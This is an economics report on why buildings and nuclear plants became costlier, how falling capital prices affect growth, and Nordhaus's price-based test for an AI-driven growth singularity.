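McNerney and colleagues show that when a product's components improve at different rates, the slowest-improving one sets the long-run rate for the whole product. Even if the electronics in a machine tool become almost free, as design did in the earlier example, the buyer still has to pay for the castings, spindles and bearings.

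### Why buildings became more expensive

Structures have become more expensive relative to consumption, so by the accounting rule either productivity has grown more slowly in construction than in the rest of the economy, or builders' input costs or markups have risen unusually fast. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) checks each possibility. Between 1950 and 1969, construction prices and prices in general both rose by 2.4% a year. From 1970 on, construction prices rose by 5.5% a year and general prices by 3.4%.

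Input costs explain little of this gap. The prices of builders' materials rose about as fast as prices in general, and pay per worker rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the whole economy. Markups also explain little, because builders' margins over cost grew by about 0.02% a year. The remaining explanation is productivity. In the official figures, output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than elsewhere, so a lack of equipment does not explain the decline.

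Statisticians calculate real construction output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index overstates price increases, it understates productivity growth by the same amount, so the price and productivity series are not independent evidence. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as in the whole economy.

Counting houses avoids this problem. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 houses per employee per year in the early 1990s, but only 2.35 in the late 2010s. The average new house became larger over that period, but floor area per employee still grew by only 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. For apartment buildings, neither units nor floor area per employee showed an upward trend.

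New houses may also be better in ways that floor area doesn't measure. To look for such improvements, Garcia and Molloy (2025), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, use a commercial cost guide to price houses with the same specification, down to the length and material of the kitchen counters, in different years. From 1987 to 2019 the cost of these houses rose by 3.2% a year on average, exactly as fast as the official index. They also find that better energy efficiency added only about 0.2% a year to the value of a house.

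They also test the extreme assumption that every new house was of low quality in 1987 and of high quality in 2019. Houses that tax assessors rate as high quality sell for about 18% more than otherwise similar houses, so in this case the official index would have overstated price increases by about 0.5 percentage points a year. A statistical estimate of the effect of unobserved quality gives at most 0.8 points. For construction as a whole, these tests give the upper limit of 0.5 points a year mentioned earlier. That is too little to make construction resemble other industries, though it could turn a modest decline into near-stagnation.

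Builders have adopted useful tools, such as nail guns and design software. Garcia and Molloy cite a study of 200 construction tasks by Goodrum, Haas and Glover, which found that output per hour rose by 31% on average between 1976 and 1998. But these gains did not make whole buildings cheaper, perhaps because builders added new tasks, including safety work, or lost the time they saved to delays and poor coordination.

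D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, argue that the main problem is regulation. They first show that construction can become more productive. Homes built per construction worker stayed roughly flat from 1900 to the mid-1930s, then rose steeply until about 1970, often faster than cars built per car worker. In that period, large firms such as William Levitt's built thousands of similar houses on a single tract. After 1970, homes per worker fell, while carmakers kept improving. Cars per employee rose from 4.8 in 1939 to about 25 in 2020, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*.

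Local governments adopted many more land-use rules at about the time construction productivity began to fall. In the model of D'Amico and colleagues, a large project is less likely to get a permit than a small one, so builders propose smaller projects. Smaller projects lead to smaller firms, because managers can't supervise a hundred sites of two houses as easily as two sites of a hundred. Small firms have less reason to invest in new technology, since they can use it on fewer houses.

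Several facts support this account. Of the workers who build new single-family homes, 40% work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers. Housebuilders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. The share of housing in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. After 1970, patents per employee rose rapidly in manufacturing but declined in construction.

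D'Amico and colleagues estimate that if size causes half of the productivity difference between large and small firms, American housebuilders would be about 60% more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. That is a large gain, but manufacturing productivity has risen more than ninefold since 1950. Differences between places are smaller still, with revenue per construction employee only about 5% lower under regulation like San Francisco's than under regulation like Atlanta's. This comparison may miss the most important effect, because if small firms across the country develop little new technology, builders in lightly regulated cities suffer too. Still, the local evidence alone can't account for a decline of 40%.

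Garcia and Molloy find that between 1980 and 2019, productivity in building single-family homes fell most in areas with tight limits on housing supply. Among types of regulation, slow permitting was most closely associated with the decline. Productivity did better where more of the construction took place away from city centres, perhaps because projects there can be larger. These are correlations, and restrictive places may also differ in other ways.

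American land-use rules can't be the whole explanation either, because construction productivity has lagged in many countries. Goolsbee and Syverson report that in 29 mostly rich countries, output per construction worker grew by 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole. If input costs and markups changed at the same rate in construction as in the rest of the economy, that gap would raise the relative price of buildings by about 1.2% a year. Other countries have planning rules too, but some of the problem probably lies in the work itself. A factory can repeat the same steps in the same place, whereas builders face a new site, new subcontractors and new weather with almost every project.

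### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power stations show how expensive it can be to build a complicated machine on site. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time cumulative capacity doubled, whereas planners usually assume they fall by 1–10%. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely built reactor designs, so the increase was not caused by mixing different designs. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

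The researchers then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These included engineering, scheduling, supervision and temporary construction buildings, but not the reactor or other equipment. A government cost report from the time listed changing safety rules, redesign during construction, rework and low morale among the causes.

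Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Its design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by about 40%, and the amount of concrete by about 50%. In interviews, skilled workers said they could do no productive work for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, work areas were overcrowded, or crews' schedules clashed. After 1987, a new reactor design let air cool the steel shell naturally in an emergency, but it required steel five times as thick. That change accounted for 70% of the further cost increase up to 2017.

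Safety regulation was an important cause, but not the only one. The researchers attribute roughly 30% of the increase in containment costs to inspections and other safety procedures that interrupted the work. They admit that the effect of safety regulation is hard to separate from other causes, because a single design change can serve both safety and simplicity.

Factory production did not solve the problem either. The newer design used prefabricated steel modules, but workers still had to weld them together, connect pipes and cables, and pass quality checks. At the two most recent American construction sites, crews installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

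Nuclear plants are an extreme case because of their safety requirements, and few other structures have risen as much in cost. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than most countries, although there are few independently checked cost figures. But data centres, chip factories and ordinary power stations also combine expensive equipment with site work, and late materials or changes of plan during construction can delay any of them.

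### What cheap design and robot labour could change

AI could reduce these costs by doing design and planning, and by controlling robots that do physical work. The table sorts the main costs by how directly these uses would reduce them.

| Cost | Cheap AI design and planning | Cheap robot labour | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and supervision | Removes much of it | Less supervision of workers | Rework when rules or plans change |
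| Factory and site labour | Simpler designs need fewer hours | Removes most of it | The cost of the robots |
| Materials and energy | Better designs use less | Lower labour costs at suppliers | Ore, energy and processing plants |
| Land | Little effect | Little effect | Scarce sites |
| Permits and inspections | Faster applications | Little effect | Decisions by officials and courts |
| Testing | Simulation replaces some tests | Tests can run day and night | Time for wear and faults to appear |
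| Tariffs | No effect | No effect | Government policy |

Robot labour would have its largest direct effect on the price of buildings. Goolsbee and Syverson find that labour accounted for about 42% of construction revenue in the late 2010s, materials and other purchases 49%, and capital 9%. If robots did all the site work for free and everything else cost the same, buildings would be about 42% cheaper. Structures were 81% more expensive relative to output in 2020 than in 1970, so free labour would return them to roughly their 1970 relative price (own calculation). Larger declines would also require cheaper materials, whose cost depends partly on labour in mines, mills and cement works.

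Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that automated concrete work and better site management would reduce the cost of a nuclear containment building by 34% compared with 2017. It would still cost 30% more than in 1976, because the newer design uses much more material. Stronger steel and concrete would save 37%, although the special concrete costs ten times as much as standard concrete. An AI could save more by finding a safe design with a thinner shell, but the regulator would have to approve it.

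The first effect of AI on machinery would probably be better designs. Products with fairly independent parts would benefit most, while engines and machine tools, whose parts are more interdependent, would need many more attempts for the same improvement. Some of those attempts need physical tests. A computer can simulate how a gearbox carries a load, but a manufacturer may still have to run the real one for months to find out how it wears. More computing power lets engineers choose better prototypes and test fewer of them, but it shortens each test only if simulation can reliably replace part of it.

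Structure prices exclude land, but a firm still has to buy or rent a site before it can build. Permits raise costs mainly by delaying construction, and delays would become more expensive if growth accelerated. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on land and plans and then waits two years for permission to build. At an interest rate of 4%, the wait costs about $0.8 million. At 22%, the rate that went with 20% growth in the earlier example, it costs about $4.9 million (own calculation). Faster growth would give governments a stronger reason to speed up permits, but better designs and cheaper robots would not make them do so.

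## How fast prices would have to fall to transform growth

Cheaper capital raises growth through saving. If the price of all capital goods falls once by 1%, the same saving buys 1% more machines and buildings each year, and the whole stock eventually becomes 1% larger. With a capital share of 40%, this raises output by 0.4%. People who save a constant fraction of their income then save 0.4% more, which eventually makes the stock another 0.4% larger and output another 0.16% higher. These successive gains in output keep shrinking and add up to 0.67%. If the price falls by 1% every year, a new series of gains starts each year, and growth ends up 0.67 percentage points higher.

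With a capital share of 80%, each round is 80% as large as the one before, and the rounds add up to 4%. The same price decline then adds six times as much to growth.

Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) emphasise in *Accounting for Growth* that an economy has to invest to benefit from cheaper or better capital goods, whereas better management can make old machines more productive too.

### The balanced-growth formula

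Gourio and Rognlie extend this reasoning to an economy with many kinds of capital. Output Y depends on labour L, the kinds of capital K_1 to K_n, and total factor productivity A, which covers everything that makes all the inputs more productive at once:

Y = A × L^(a_L) × K_1^(a_1) × … × K_n^(a_n)

The exponents add up to one, and each equals the share of income that the input earns. Writing g for a growth rate, output growth is

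g_Y = g_A + a_L × g_L + a_1 × g_1 + … + a_n × g_n

On a steady growth path, each kind of capital grows at the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of its own price. Substituting this for g_1 to g_n puts output growth on both sides, because output growth also pays for more capital. Collecting the terms gives

g_Y − g_L = (g_A − a_K × g_R) / a_L

The left side is growth per worker. On the right, a_K is the total capital share, a_L is the labour share, and g_R is the rental-weighted growth rate of capital prices relative to consumption prices. Falling relative prices make g_R negative, which adds to growth. Dividing by the labour share accounts for the repeated rounds of saving.

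In the American data for 1970–2017, g_R was −0.41% a year. Gourio and Rognlie's results imply a capital share of about 34% and total factor productivity growth of about 0.65% a year. The formula gives (0.65 + 0.34 × 0.41) / 0.66, or about 1.2% a year.

This type of production function, called Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of substitution of one between all inputs, so each input keeps the same share of income however cheap it becomes. The model also assumes competitive markets and steady trends. It takes capital prices as given, so one more machine requires giving up the same amount of consumption no matter how much people are investing.

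### What cheaper capital has contributed so far

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, concluded that progress in making capital goods accounted for most of America's postwar growth. Gourio and Rognlie report the paper's figure as 58%. Using the formula with better data on the many kinds of capital, Gourio and Rognlie find a much smaller share. Output per hour grew 1.19% a year from 1970 to 2017, and cheaper capital contributed only 0.21 percentage points of that, or 17%.

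Much of the gap comes from prices. Greenwood and Jovanovic repeat the older calculation with an equipment share of 17% of income, a structures share of 13%, and equipment prices that fall by 4% a year. Equipment then adds 0.17 × 4 / 0.70, or 0.97 percentage points a year to growth, which they put at 63% of the total. BEA's equipment prices fell by only 2.8% a year between 1970 and 2017, which would reduce the contribution to 0.68 points. The older model also holds the price of structures constant, whereas BEA's prices for business structures rose by 1% a year. Including that increase subtracts another 0.19 points and leaves 0.49 (own calculation).

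Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study counts as capital. Equipment makes up 57% of capital income in the older model but only 28% in Gourio and Rognlie's data, where housing alone makes up 35% (own calculation). The two studies also cover different periods. The choice of index weights explains less of the gap, because the older model already separates equipment from structures. But that choice matters a great deal to anyone who uses a single price index for all capital, as the last column shows.

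| Period | Growth of output per hour | From cheaper capital, rental weights | From cheaper capital, investment weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1984 | 1.17% | −0.08 points | 0.11 points |
| 1985–2005 | 1.49% | 0.37 points | 0.75 points |
| 2006–2017 | 0.68% | 0.29 points | 0.64 points |
| 1970–2017 | 1.19% | 0.21 points | 0.52 points |

In these figures, from Gourio and Rognlie, cheaper capital's share of growth rose from 25% in 1985–2005 to 42% in 2006–2017 only because total growth more than halved. Its contribution in percentage points fell.

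The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) reaches a higher total, attributing 37% of growth to progress in equipment and 15% to progress in structures. The structures figure is doubtful. The economists had no quality-adjusted prices for buildings, so they used rents at 200 office buildings, which were about 1.5% lower for each year of a building's age. From this they inferred that a given amount of consumption buys 1% more building each year. For that to be right, BEA's index would have to be wrong by two percentage points a year, about four times Garcia and Molloy's upper limit.

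Cheaper capital may also speed up research. The formula leaves out this effect because it takes total factor productivity as given. In Choi and Lee's model, laboratories also use equipment and structures. Since 1970, cheaper equipment has added 1.32 percentage points a year to American growth in the model, while more expensive structures have subtracted 0.50. The net gain is 0.82 of the model's 1.46 points of annual growth. Without the research effect, the same price changes would add only about 0.31 points (own calculation), which is close to Gourio and Rognlie's result. The size of the research effect depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which economists know much less precisely than the price of equipment.

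Even the highest of these estimates is about one percentage point a year. A growth explosion would need ten or twenty times as much.

### The price decline needed for ten more points of growth

The formula can also run backwards, from a desired increase in growth to the price decline that would produce it:

required price decline per year = extra growth × labour share / capital share

With a capital share of 40%, ten extra points of growth require capital prices to fall by 10 × 0.60 / 0.40, or 15% a year. With a share of 80%, prices need to fall by only 10 × 0.20 / 0.80, or 2.5% a year. The table also gives the decline needed for 18 extra points, which would raise growth from 2% to Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. The last column assumes total factor productivity and capital prices continue their average trends from 1970–2017. All figures are this report's own calculations from the formula, which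 is exact only for continuously compounded rates, so the large figures are approximate.

| Capital share | Price decline for 10 extra points | Price decline for 18 extra points | Long-run growth per worker on past trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 19% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 15% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21% |

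At today's capital share, capital prices would have to fall far faster than any decline on record to transform growth. A fall of 15% a year would cut the price of a $10 million factory to about $2 million in a decade. Computer prices have sustained a decline like that, but the price of capital as a whole has fallen almost 40 times more slowly.

At a capital share of 95%, even the slow price declines of the past half-century would eventually be compatible with growth of about 21% a year. A higher capital share amplifies the effects of both falling prices and ordinary productivity growth. Total factor productivity growth of 0.65% a year adds about one percentage point to growth at today's share and 13 percentage points at a share of 95%.

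How fast capital prices must fall to produce explosive growth therefore depends on how much of the work capital does. A 2% annual decline would make little difference to growth in an economy where workers earn 60% of income, but a large difference where they earn 10%.

### Could computers do it alone?

Computer prices already fall fast enough on their long-run trend of 16% a year, although the official decline has nearly stopped since 2010. But computers make up only about 2% of the rental index. If other capital prices stayed flat, computers would need a weight of 15/16, or 94%, for the whole index to fall by 15% a year (own calculation). At a capital share of 40%, income from computers would then have to be nearly 38% of national income, compared with about 0.7% in the 1970–2017 data. Income from buildings, vehicles and all other machinery together would be less than 3%.

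In that calculation, computers displace only other capital. If AI does work that people now do, computers would take income from labour instead. Suppose other capital keeps 40% of income and its price stays flat. To add ten points to growth, computers would then need to earn about 23% of income, leaving 37% for workers (own calculation). The average price of capital would fall by only about 6% a year, because computers would make up 37% of the capital price index.

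This is still a thirtyfold increase in computers' share of income, and it requires their prices to return to the old trend. But it is much less extreme than 94% of the index, and it does not require cheap factories. A price test for a 15% decline in all capital would miss this kind of acceleration. The calculation assumes that computers can keep taking over work while factories and vehicles stay expensive. That would be harder if production needs computers, factories and vehicles in fairly fixed proportions.

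### Where the formula stops applying

The formula gives the growth rate an economy eventually reaches, but getting there can take decades. Take an economy with a constant saving rate, depreciation of 5.4% a year and a capital stock that initially grows by 1.6% a year. With a capital share of 40% and prices falling by 15% a year, growth gets halfway to its new rate in about nine years. With a share of 80% and prices falling by 2.5% a year, it takes about 33 years. In the table's last row, growth would take about a century to reach even 10% (own calculation). The transition would be faster if people saved more, or if automation immediately made existing machines much more productive. Without such changes, slow price declines don't produce a growth explosion quickly, even with a high capital share.

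New technology can slow growth at first. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulate an economy in which progress in capital goods accelerates from 3.5% to 5% a year, but firms adopt the new technology gradually and need time to learn how to use it. Productivity falls behind its old path and takes about 30 years to catch up, or about 20 without the learning costs. Greenwood and Jovanovic chose these delays to resemble those of earlier technologies, and AI could spread faster. But the formula leaves out such delays, so it can be badly wrong about the first decades after prices start falling.

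Holding income shares fixed is an even bigger limitation. The table compares economies with different capital shares, so it can't show how one economy moves from 40% to 80%. Choi and Lee's estimates reject Cobb-Douglas for the United States. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between equipment and skilled labour, which makes them complements, and 2.2 between structures and unskilled labour, which makes them substitutes. A large fall in prices would therefore change the income shares, which would in turn change the required price decline.

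The research channel reduces how fast prices would have to fall. In Choi and Lee's model, which has a capital share of 38%, the prices of equipment and structures would both have to fall by about 10.5% a year to add ten percentage points to growth, compared with 16.4% without the research channel (own calculation). The model was fitted to ordinary American growth, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond its data.

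The formula measures output by its worth in consumption, whereas official real GDP also counts the growing quantity of capital goods. Moura (2020), in *Total factor productivity and the measurement of neutral technology*, shows that official GDP therefore grows faster than output measured in consumption when capital gets cheaper. If investment is 20% of GDP and capital prices fall by 15% a year, the difference is about three percentage points a year, so ten extra points of growth in the formula would appear as about 13 in the official statistics (own calculation). Moura also warns that prices reliably measure technology only under strong assumptions, partly because markups can change too.

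The formula cannot be used when the labour share is zero, because it would require dividing by zero. If machines do all the work, output grows in proportion to the capital stock. How fast the stock grows depends on how much capital a year's saving can buy, and so on the *level* of capital prices. If machines are cheap enough relative to what they produce, such an economy can keep growing rapidly even if their price never falls again.

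## Nordhaus's test of capital prices

Unlike the balanced-growth formula, Nordhaus's model lets capital's share of income change. It has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other is labour, which grows slowly or not at all:

Y = F(A × K, L)

Here Y is output, K is the quantity of information capital, A is how much work each unit of it can do, and L is labour. A grows at a constant rate h that nothing in the economy affects, so better AI does not speed up research. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into capital, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at

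g_K = s × Y/K − d

and output grows at

g_Y = a_K × (h + g_K) + (1 − a_K) × g_L

where a_K is capital's share of income and g_L is the growth of labour. The share is the weight on the fast-growing input, and the elasticity of substitution determines whether it rises or falls. The table starts from a share of 40% and lets effective capital per worker (A × K / L) grow 100-fold and then 10,000-fold. The last column assumes that capital improves by 10% a year and labour stays constant (own calculations from Nordhaus's equations).

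| Elasticity of substitution | Share after 100-fold growth | Share after 10,000-fold growth | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 6.7% a year |
| 1.25 | 63% | 81% | Rises without limit |

With an elasticity below one, extra computing power is worth less and less without more people to use it. Capital's share shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows only as fast as labour. If the elasticity is exactly one, capital's share stays constant and growth settles at a constant rate.

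With an elasticity above one, growth accelerates for two reasons. First, capital's share rises, which gives more weight to the fast-growing input. If the share is 40% and the capital stock grows by 5% a year, output grows by 0.4 × (10 + 5), or 6%. If the share is 80% and the stock grows by 15%, output grows by 0.8 × (10 + 15), or 20%.

The second reason becomes the main one once the share is close to 100%. Output is then proportional to A × K, so each unit of capital produces 10% more every year. People save a constant fraction of output, and output is growing relative to the capital stock, so the stock grows faster and faster. Suppose they save 20%, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a year's output is worth half the capital stock. Output then grows by 10 + 20 × 0.5 − 5, or 15% a year. Seven years later, output per unit of capital has doubled and growth is 25% a year. After another seven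 years, growth is 45%.

Nordhaus simulated the case with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, and it "goes off the charts after about 70 years". By year 80, wages are also growing by 200% a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

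### Which price falls in the model

The model has a single good that people can either consume or invest, so a unit of capital always costs one unit of output. The price per efficiency unit, however, falls as capital improves. If capital improves by 10% a year, the same money buys about 800 times as much computing after 70 years (own calculation).

The price of an efficiency unit relative to output falls at the same rate in year 1 as in year 80, when growth is already explosive. The accelerating decline that Nordhaus looked for must therefore have another cause, and there are two candidates.

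How fast the average price of capital falls depends on the mix of capital goods. If information capital gets 10% cheaper a year and all other capital stays at the same price, the average falls by 1% a year when information capital is a tenth of the total and by 8% when it is four-fifths. Relative to wages, the price of an efficiency unit of information capital falls by 10% a year plus the growth rate of wages, which becomes enormous in the simulation.

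Neither requires lathes or buildings to become cheaper. The formal model counts them as part of labor, L, rather than capital, because Nordhaus chose to "sweep all other capital into labor". Growth in this model can explode while their prices stay the same. But the model requires that information capital can readily replace everything in L, buildings and lathes as well as workers, which is a much stronger assumption than that computers can replace office staff.

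The purchase price is also a poor guide to the cost of using capital in this model. Nordhaus's equations imply that interest rates rise as growth accelerates, although he wrote that they would fall to zero. When each unit of capital produces 10% more every year, the return on it keeps rising. The purchase price of an efficiency unit keeps falling indefinitely, but the rising return increasingly offsets the effect on its user cost. Starting from a capital share of 40%, the user cost relative to output falls about 40-fold in total and then levels off (own calculation).

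### The 2015 test

Nordhaus listed six signs on the production side of the economy that a Singularity is approaching. The third was that capital goods should get cheaper relative to output, and that the price of all capital should eventually fall as fast as the price of information capital.

To test this, he divided the value of the American capital stock by BEA's index of its quantity to get a price index with stock weights. He then compared this index with wages, reasoning that this ratio is what matters for production in the model. The price of all private fixed assets fell relative to wages by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012. He scored the test as negative because these declines were small and did not accelerate.

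Nordhaus's prediction compared the price of capital with the price of output, while this result compares it with wages. His table of real wages, which divides pay by the price of output, can be used to convert the result. If capital prices fell by 1.4% a year relative to wages, and wages rose by 1.8% a year relative to output prices, then capital prices rose by about 0.4% a year relative to output prices. The last column below is this report's own calculation.

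| Period | Price of capital relative to wages | Wages relative to output prices | Price of capital relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −1.4% | +1.8% | +0.4% |
| 1990–2000 | −1.5% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
| 2000–2012 | −0.5% | +1.1% | +0.6% |

So capital as a whole became slightly more expensive relative to output, and its price fell relative to wages only because wages grew. The last wage figure runs to 2013, one year longer than the price figure, but that can't turn the increase relative to output into a decrease, because wages would have had to rise by about 8% in 2013 alone. These wage figures are for the whole economy. Using Nordhaus's figures for private business, where wages grew faster, the price of capital rose by about 1% a year relative to output.

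Nordhaus introduced the test by saying that the prices of investment and capital goods had fallen relative to output for most of the past half-century. This is true when goods are weighted by annual investment, but his own figures show it is false for the capital stock. Using Gourio and Rognlie's rental-weighted index would not change the test's result, because that index also shows no acceleration after 2005.

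Dividing by wages also means that slower wage growth can look like a slower decline in capital prices. Between the 1990s and 2000–2012, the annual decline in the price of capital relative to wages slowed by one percentage point, and a 0.9-point slowdown in wage growth accounts for nearly all of that. Nordhaus's separate test for accelerating wages was also negative, but the two results largely reflect the same slowdown in wages.

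Nordhaus also argued that measurement errors should matter less for this test, because an error in the price of investment goods also enters the price of output and partly cancels out. But investment is about a fifth of output, so only about a fifth of the error would cancel, and none of it cancels when the price of investment goods is compared with wages.

### How the test disappeared

By January 2017, Nordhaus had dropped the price test, and his revised paper does not explain why. It still has six tests, but the first is now whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one, and measurement error is now a separate test. The paper still includes the chart of capital prices relative to wages in an appendix, and a footnote still refers to the price comparison as test 3, although the third test is now capital's share of income.

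Nordhaus apparently did not repeat the price test in his 2021 article. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab website that follows signs of an AI-driven transformation, lists the article's six indicators, and none of them is a price.

AI forecasters nevertheless kept using it. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion prompted by the 2021 article, one commenter summarises six tests, reporting for one of them that capital outside of computers is getting cheaper only slowly. The list matches the one in the 2015 working paper. Nordhaus based his verdict on the price of all private fixed assets, including computers, so the commenter seems to have added the qualification "outside of computers".

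The same information does survive indirectly in another test, which is that the quantity of capital should rise ever faster relative to output. The footnote gives the identity that links them:

K/Y = (value of capital / value of output) ÷ (price of capital / price of output)

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output. If the price of capital halves relative to the price of output and the capital is still worth three years of output, the country must have twice as much capital per unit of output. A falling relative price of capital therefore raises the real capital-output ratio unless the value of capital also falls relative to output.

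In the American data this ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012. The rising relative price of capital accounts for most or all of the decline in the first period (own calculation, approximate because Nordhaus used business output here). Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but the difference shrank from 6.4% a year in the first period to 3.9% in the last. For software it shrank from 18.2% to 3.2%.

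The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves the capital-output ratio out of its tracker because automation could raise or lower it. Some kinds of capital may multiply before automation increases output much, raising the ratio, but eventually each unit of capital should produce more, lowering it.

That objection applies to Nordhaus's model if capital means the number of machines, because the ratio then eventually falls. In efficiency units, which Nordhaus intended, the ratio rises 32-fold as capital's share goes from 40% to 80%, and then only another threefold before it levels off (own calculation, with an elasticity of 1.25). A rapid rise would therefore be a reasonable early sign, provided that statisticians measure quality well, which the price test also requires.

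### Is the elasticity above one?

Testing the elasticity first was an improvement because price changes are hard to interpret without knowing it. Nordhaus judged the evidence ambiguous and put the elasticity close to one.

Nordhaus cites the economists Karabarbounis and Neiman, who in 2014 estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 1.25, the value in his simulation. They compared countries and found that labour's share of income fell more where investment goods had become cheaper faster, as it should if the elasticity is above one. But countries differ in many other ways. In 2020 the economists Glover and Short used similar data and found that omitted variables could bias the estimate upwards. Their own estimates were below one.

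Nordhaus's estimates of the elasticity for American business depend heavily on his assumptions about technology. He calculated them from changes in income shares and in capital per worker, first assuming that technology favours neither input and then allowing a steady drift in favour of one.

| Period | No drift in technology | Steady drift allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
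| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |

Since about 1980, capital's share of income has risen along with capital per worker. One explanation is that firms readily substitute capital for labour. Another is that new technology keeps moving work from people to machines, which can raise capital's share even if the elasticity of substitution is below one. It is hard to distinguish between these explanations using aggregate data. Oberfield and Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, note that the true elasticity is difficult to recover even if this technological shift happens at a constant rate, and that estimates from aggregate data range widely.

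According to a World Economic Forum article (2016), studies of whole economies have tended to find elasticities above one, while studies of firms or plants have tended to find them below one. Some of this gap could be real, because even if a single factory may be unable to replace its workers, customers can switch to the products of a more automated factory, which also shifts the economy from labour to capital. Oberfield and Raval allowed for such shifts when they combined data on individual plants, and according to Nordhaus their 2014 estimate for American manufacturing was still only 0.7. The economist Andrew Young used data on 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005 and concluded that the aggregate elasticity was probably below 0.62.

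The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, in which Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they argue that three problems inflate it. Some results are more likely to be published than others. Some studies rely on differences between countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman did. And some ignore the condition that firms use capital until its return just covers its cost. They estimate that the average would be 0.3 without these problems.

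The correction depends on judgements about which methods are best, so 0.3 is less certain than the direction of the adjustment. Still, most of this evidence suggests that the elasticity for capital as a whole is below one. If so, the mechanism in Nordhaus's model would not start, however fast computers improved. Overcoming Bias makes a similar point, adding the low elasticity estimates to the four model predictions that Nordhaus himself had found to be wrong.

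But averages over all capital may hide important differences. Marginal Revolution's *Building more will boost labor's share* (2025) quotes the abstract of a paper on 16 advanced countries over two centuries, which finds that machinery substitutes for labour while buildings complement it. Choi and Lee's estimates suggest instead that buildings substitute for labour, at least for unskilled workers. If the long-run study is right, the average elasticity could be low even though machines already replace workers readily. But in that case, expensive buildings would limit growth even if machines were cheap.

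The model depends on another elasticity, the one between information capital and everything else. Nordhaus found only one major study of it, from 1997, which gave an estimate slightly above one with a large margin of error. He made his own estimates by comparing changes in the price of each kind of information capital with changes in its share of the capital stock. His estimate for information-processing equipment was 1.57 over 1929–2015, but only 0.71 since 2000. Since 2000, it was 0.60 for computers alone and 1.25 for software.

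These figures are rough. The method attributes every change in a good's share to its price, and when the price hardly moves it can give absurd results, such as an elasticity of 387 for research and development in the 1990s. It also measures substitution between kinds of capital and uses no data on workers. Still, the recent decline fits poorly with the model, which requires that firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. Until 2015, at least, American firms were not doing so for computer hardware.

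### Can a smooth model rule out a sudden change?

All these elasticities describe how firms used the machines of their time. Nordhaus accepts that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, but his simulation holds it constant, along with the saving rate and the rate at which capital improves. Because of these assumptions, the simulated economy approaches the Singularity gradually, and the signs appear decades in advance.

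The length of the warning depends heavily on this assumption. In 2012, information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up about 10% of American private capital. If the price of this information capital falls by 10% a year while the price of other capital stays flat, the average price of capital initially falls by 1% a year. The decline reaches 5% a year once information capital is half of the total, which takes about 88 years if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of capital is 1.25, and 11 years if it is 3 (own calculation from Nordhaus's formula for changing shares).

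If AI raised the elasticity from 1.25 to 3 within a few years, prices from before the change would show no sign of it. The average price of capital would start to fall faster only afterwards, as firms bought more computing. Nordhaus's extrapolations have the same limitation. He assumed that capital's share of income would keep rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, as it had since 2000, and so estimated that it would reach 80% around 2100.

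One of his own examples suggests why a change could be abrupt. Reducing the number of pilots in an airline cockpit from two to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. Automation that leaves one essential human in a process may do little for growth, while removing that last person could have a very large effect. A production function with a constant elasticity does not have this kind of threshold.

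The negative result is still good evidence that, up to 2012, the United States was not far along a gradual path on which information capital takes over the economy. Since then, equipment has stopped getting cheaper relative to consumption, which doesn't suggest that the country has moved onto such a path. Even if AI suddenly became able to do most work, firms would need time to build the computers and robots to do it.

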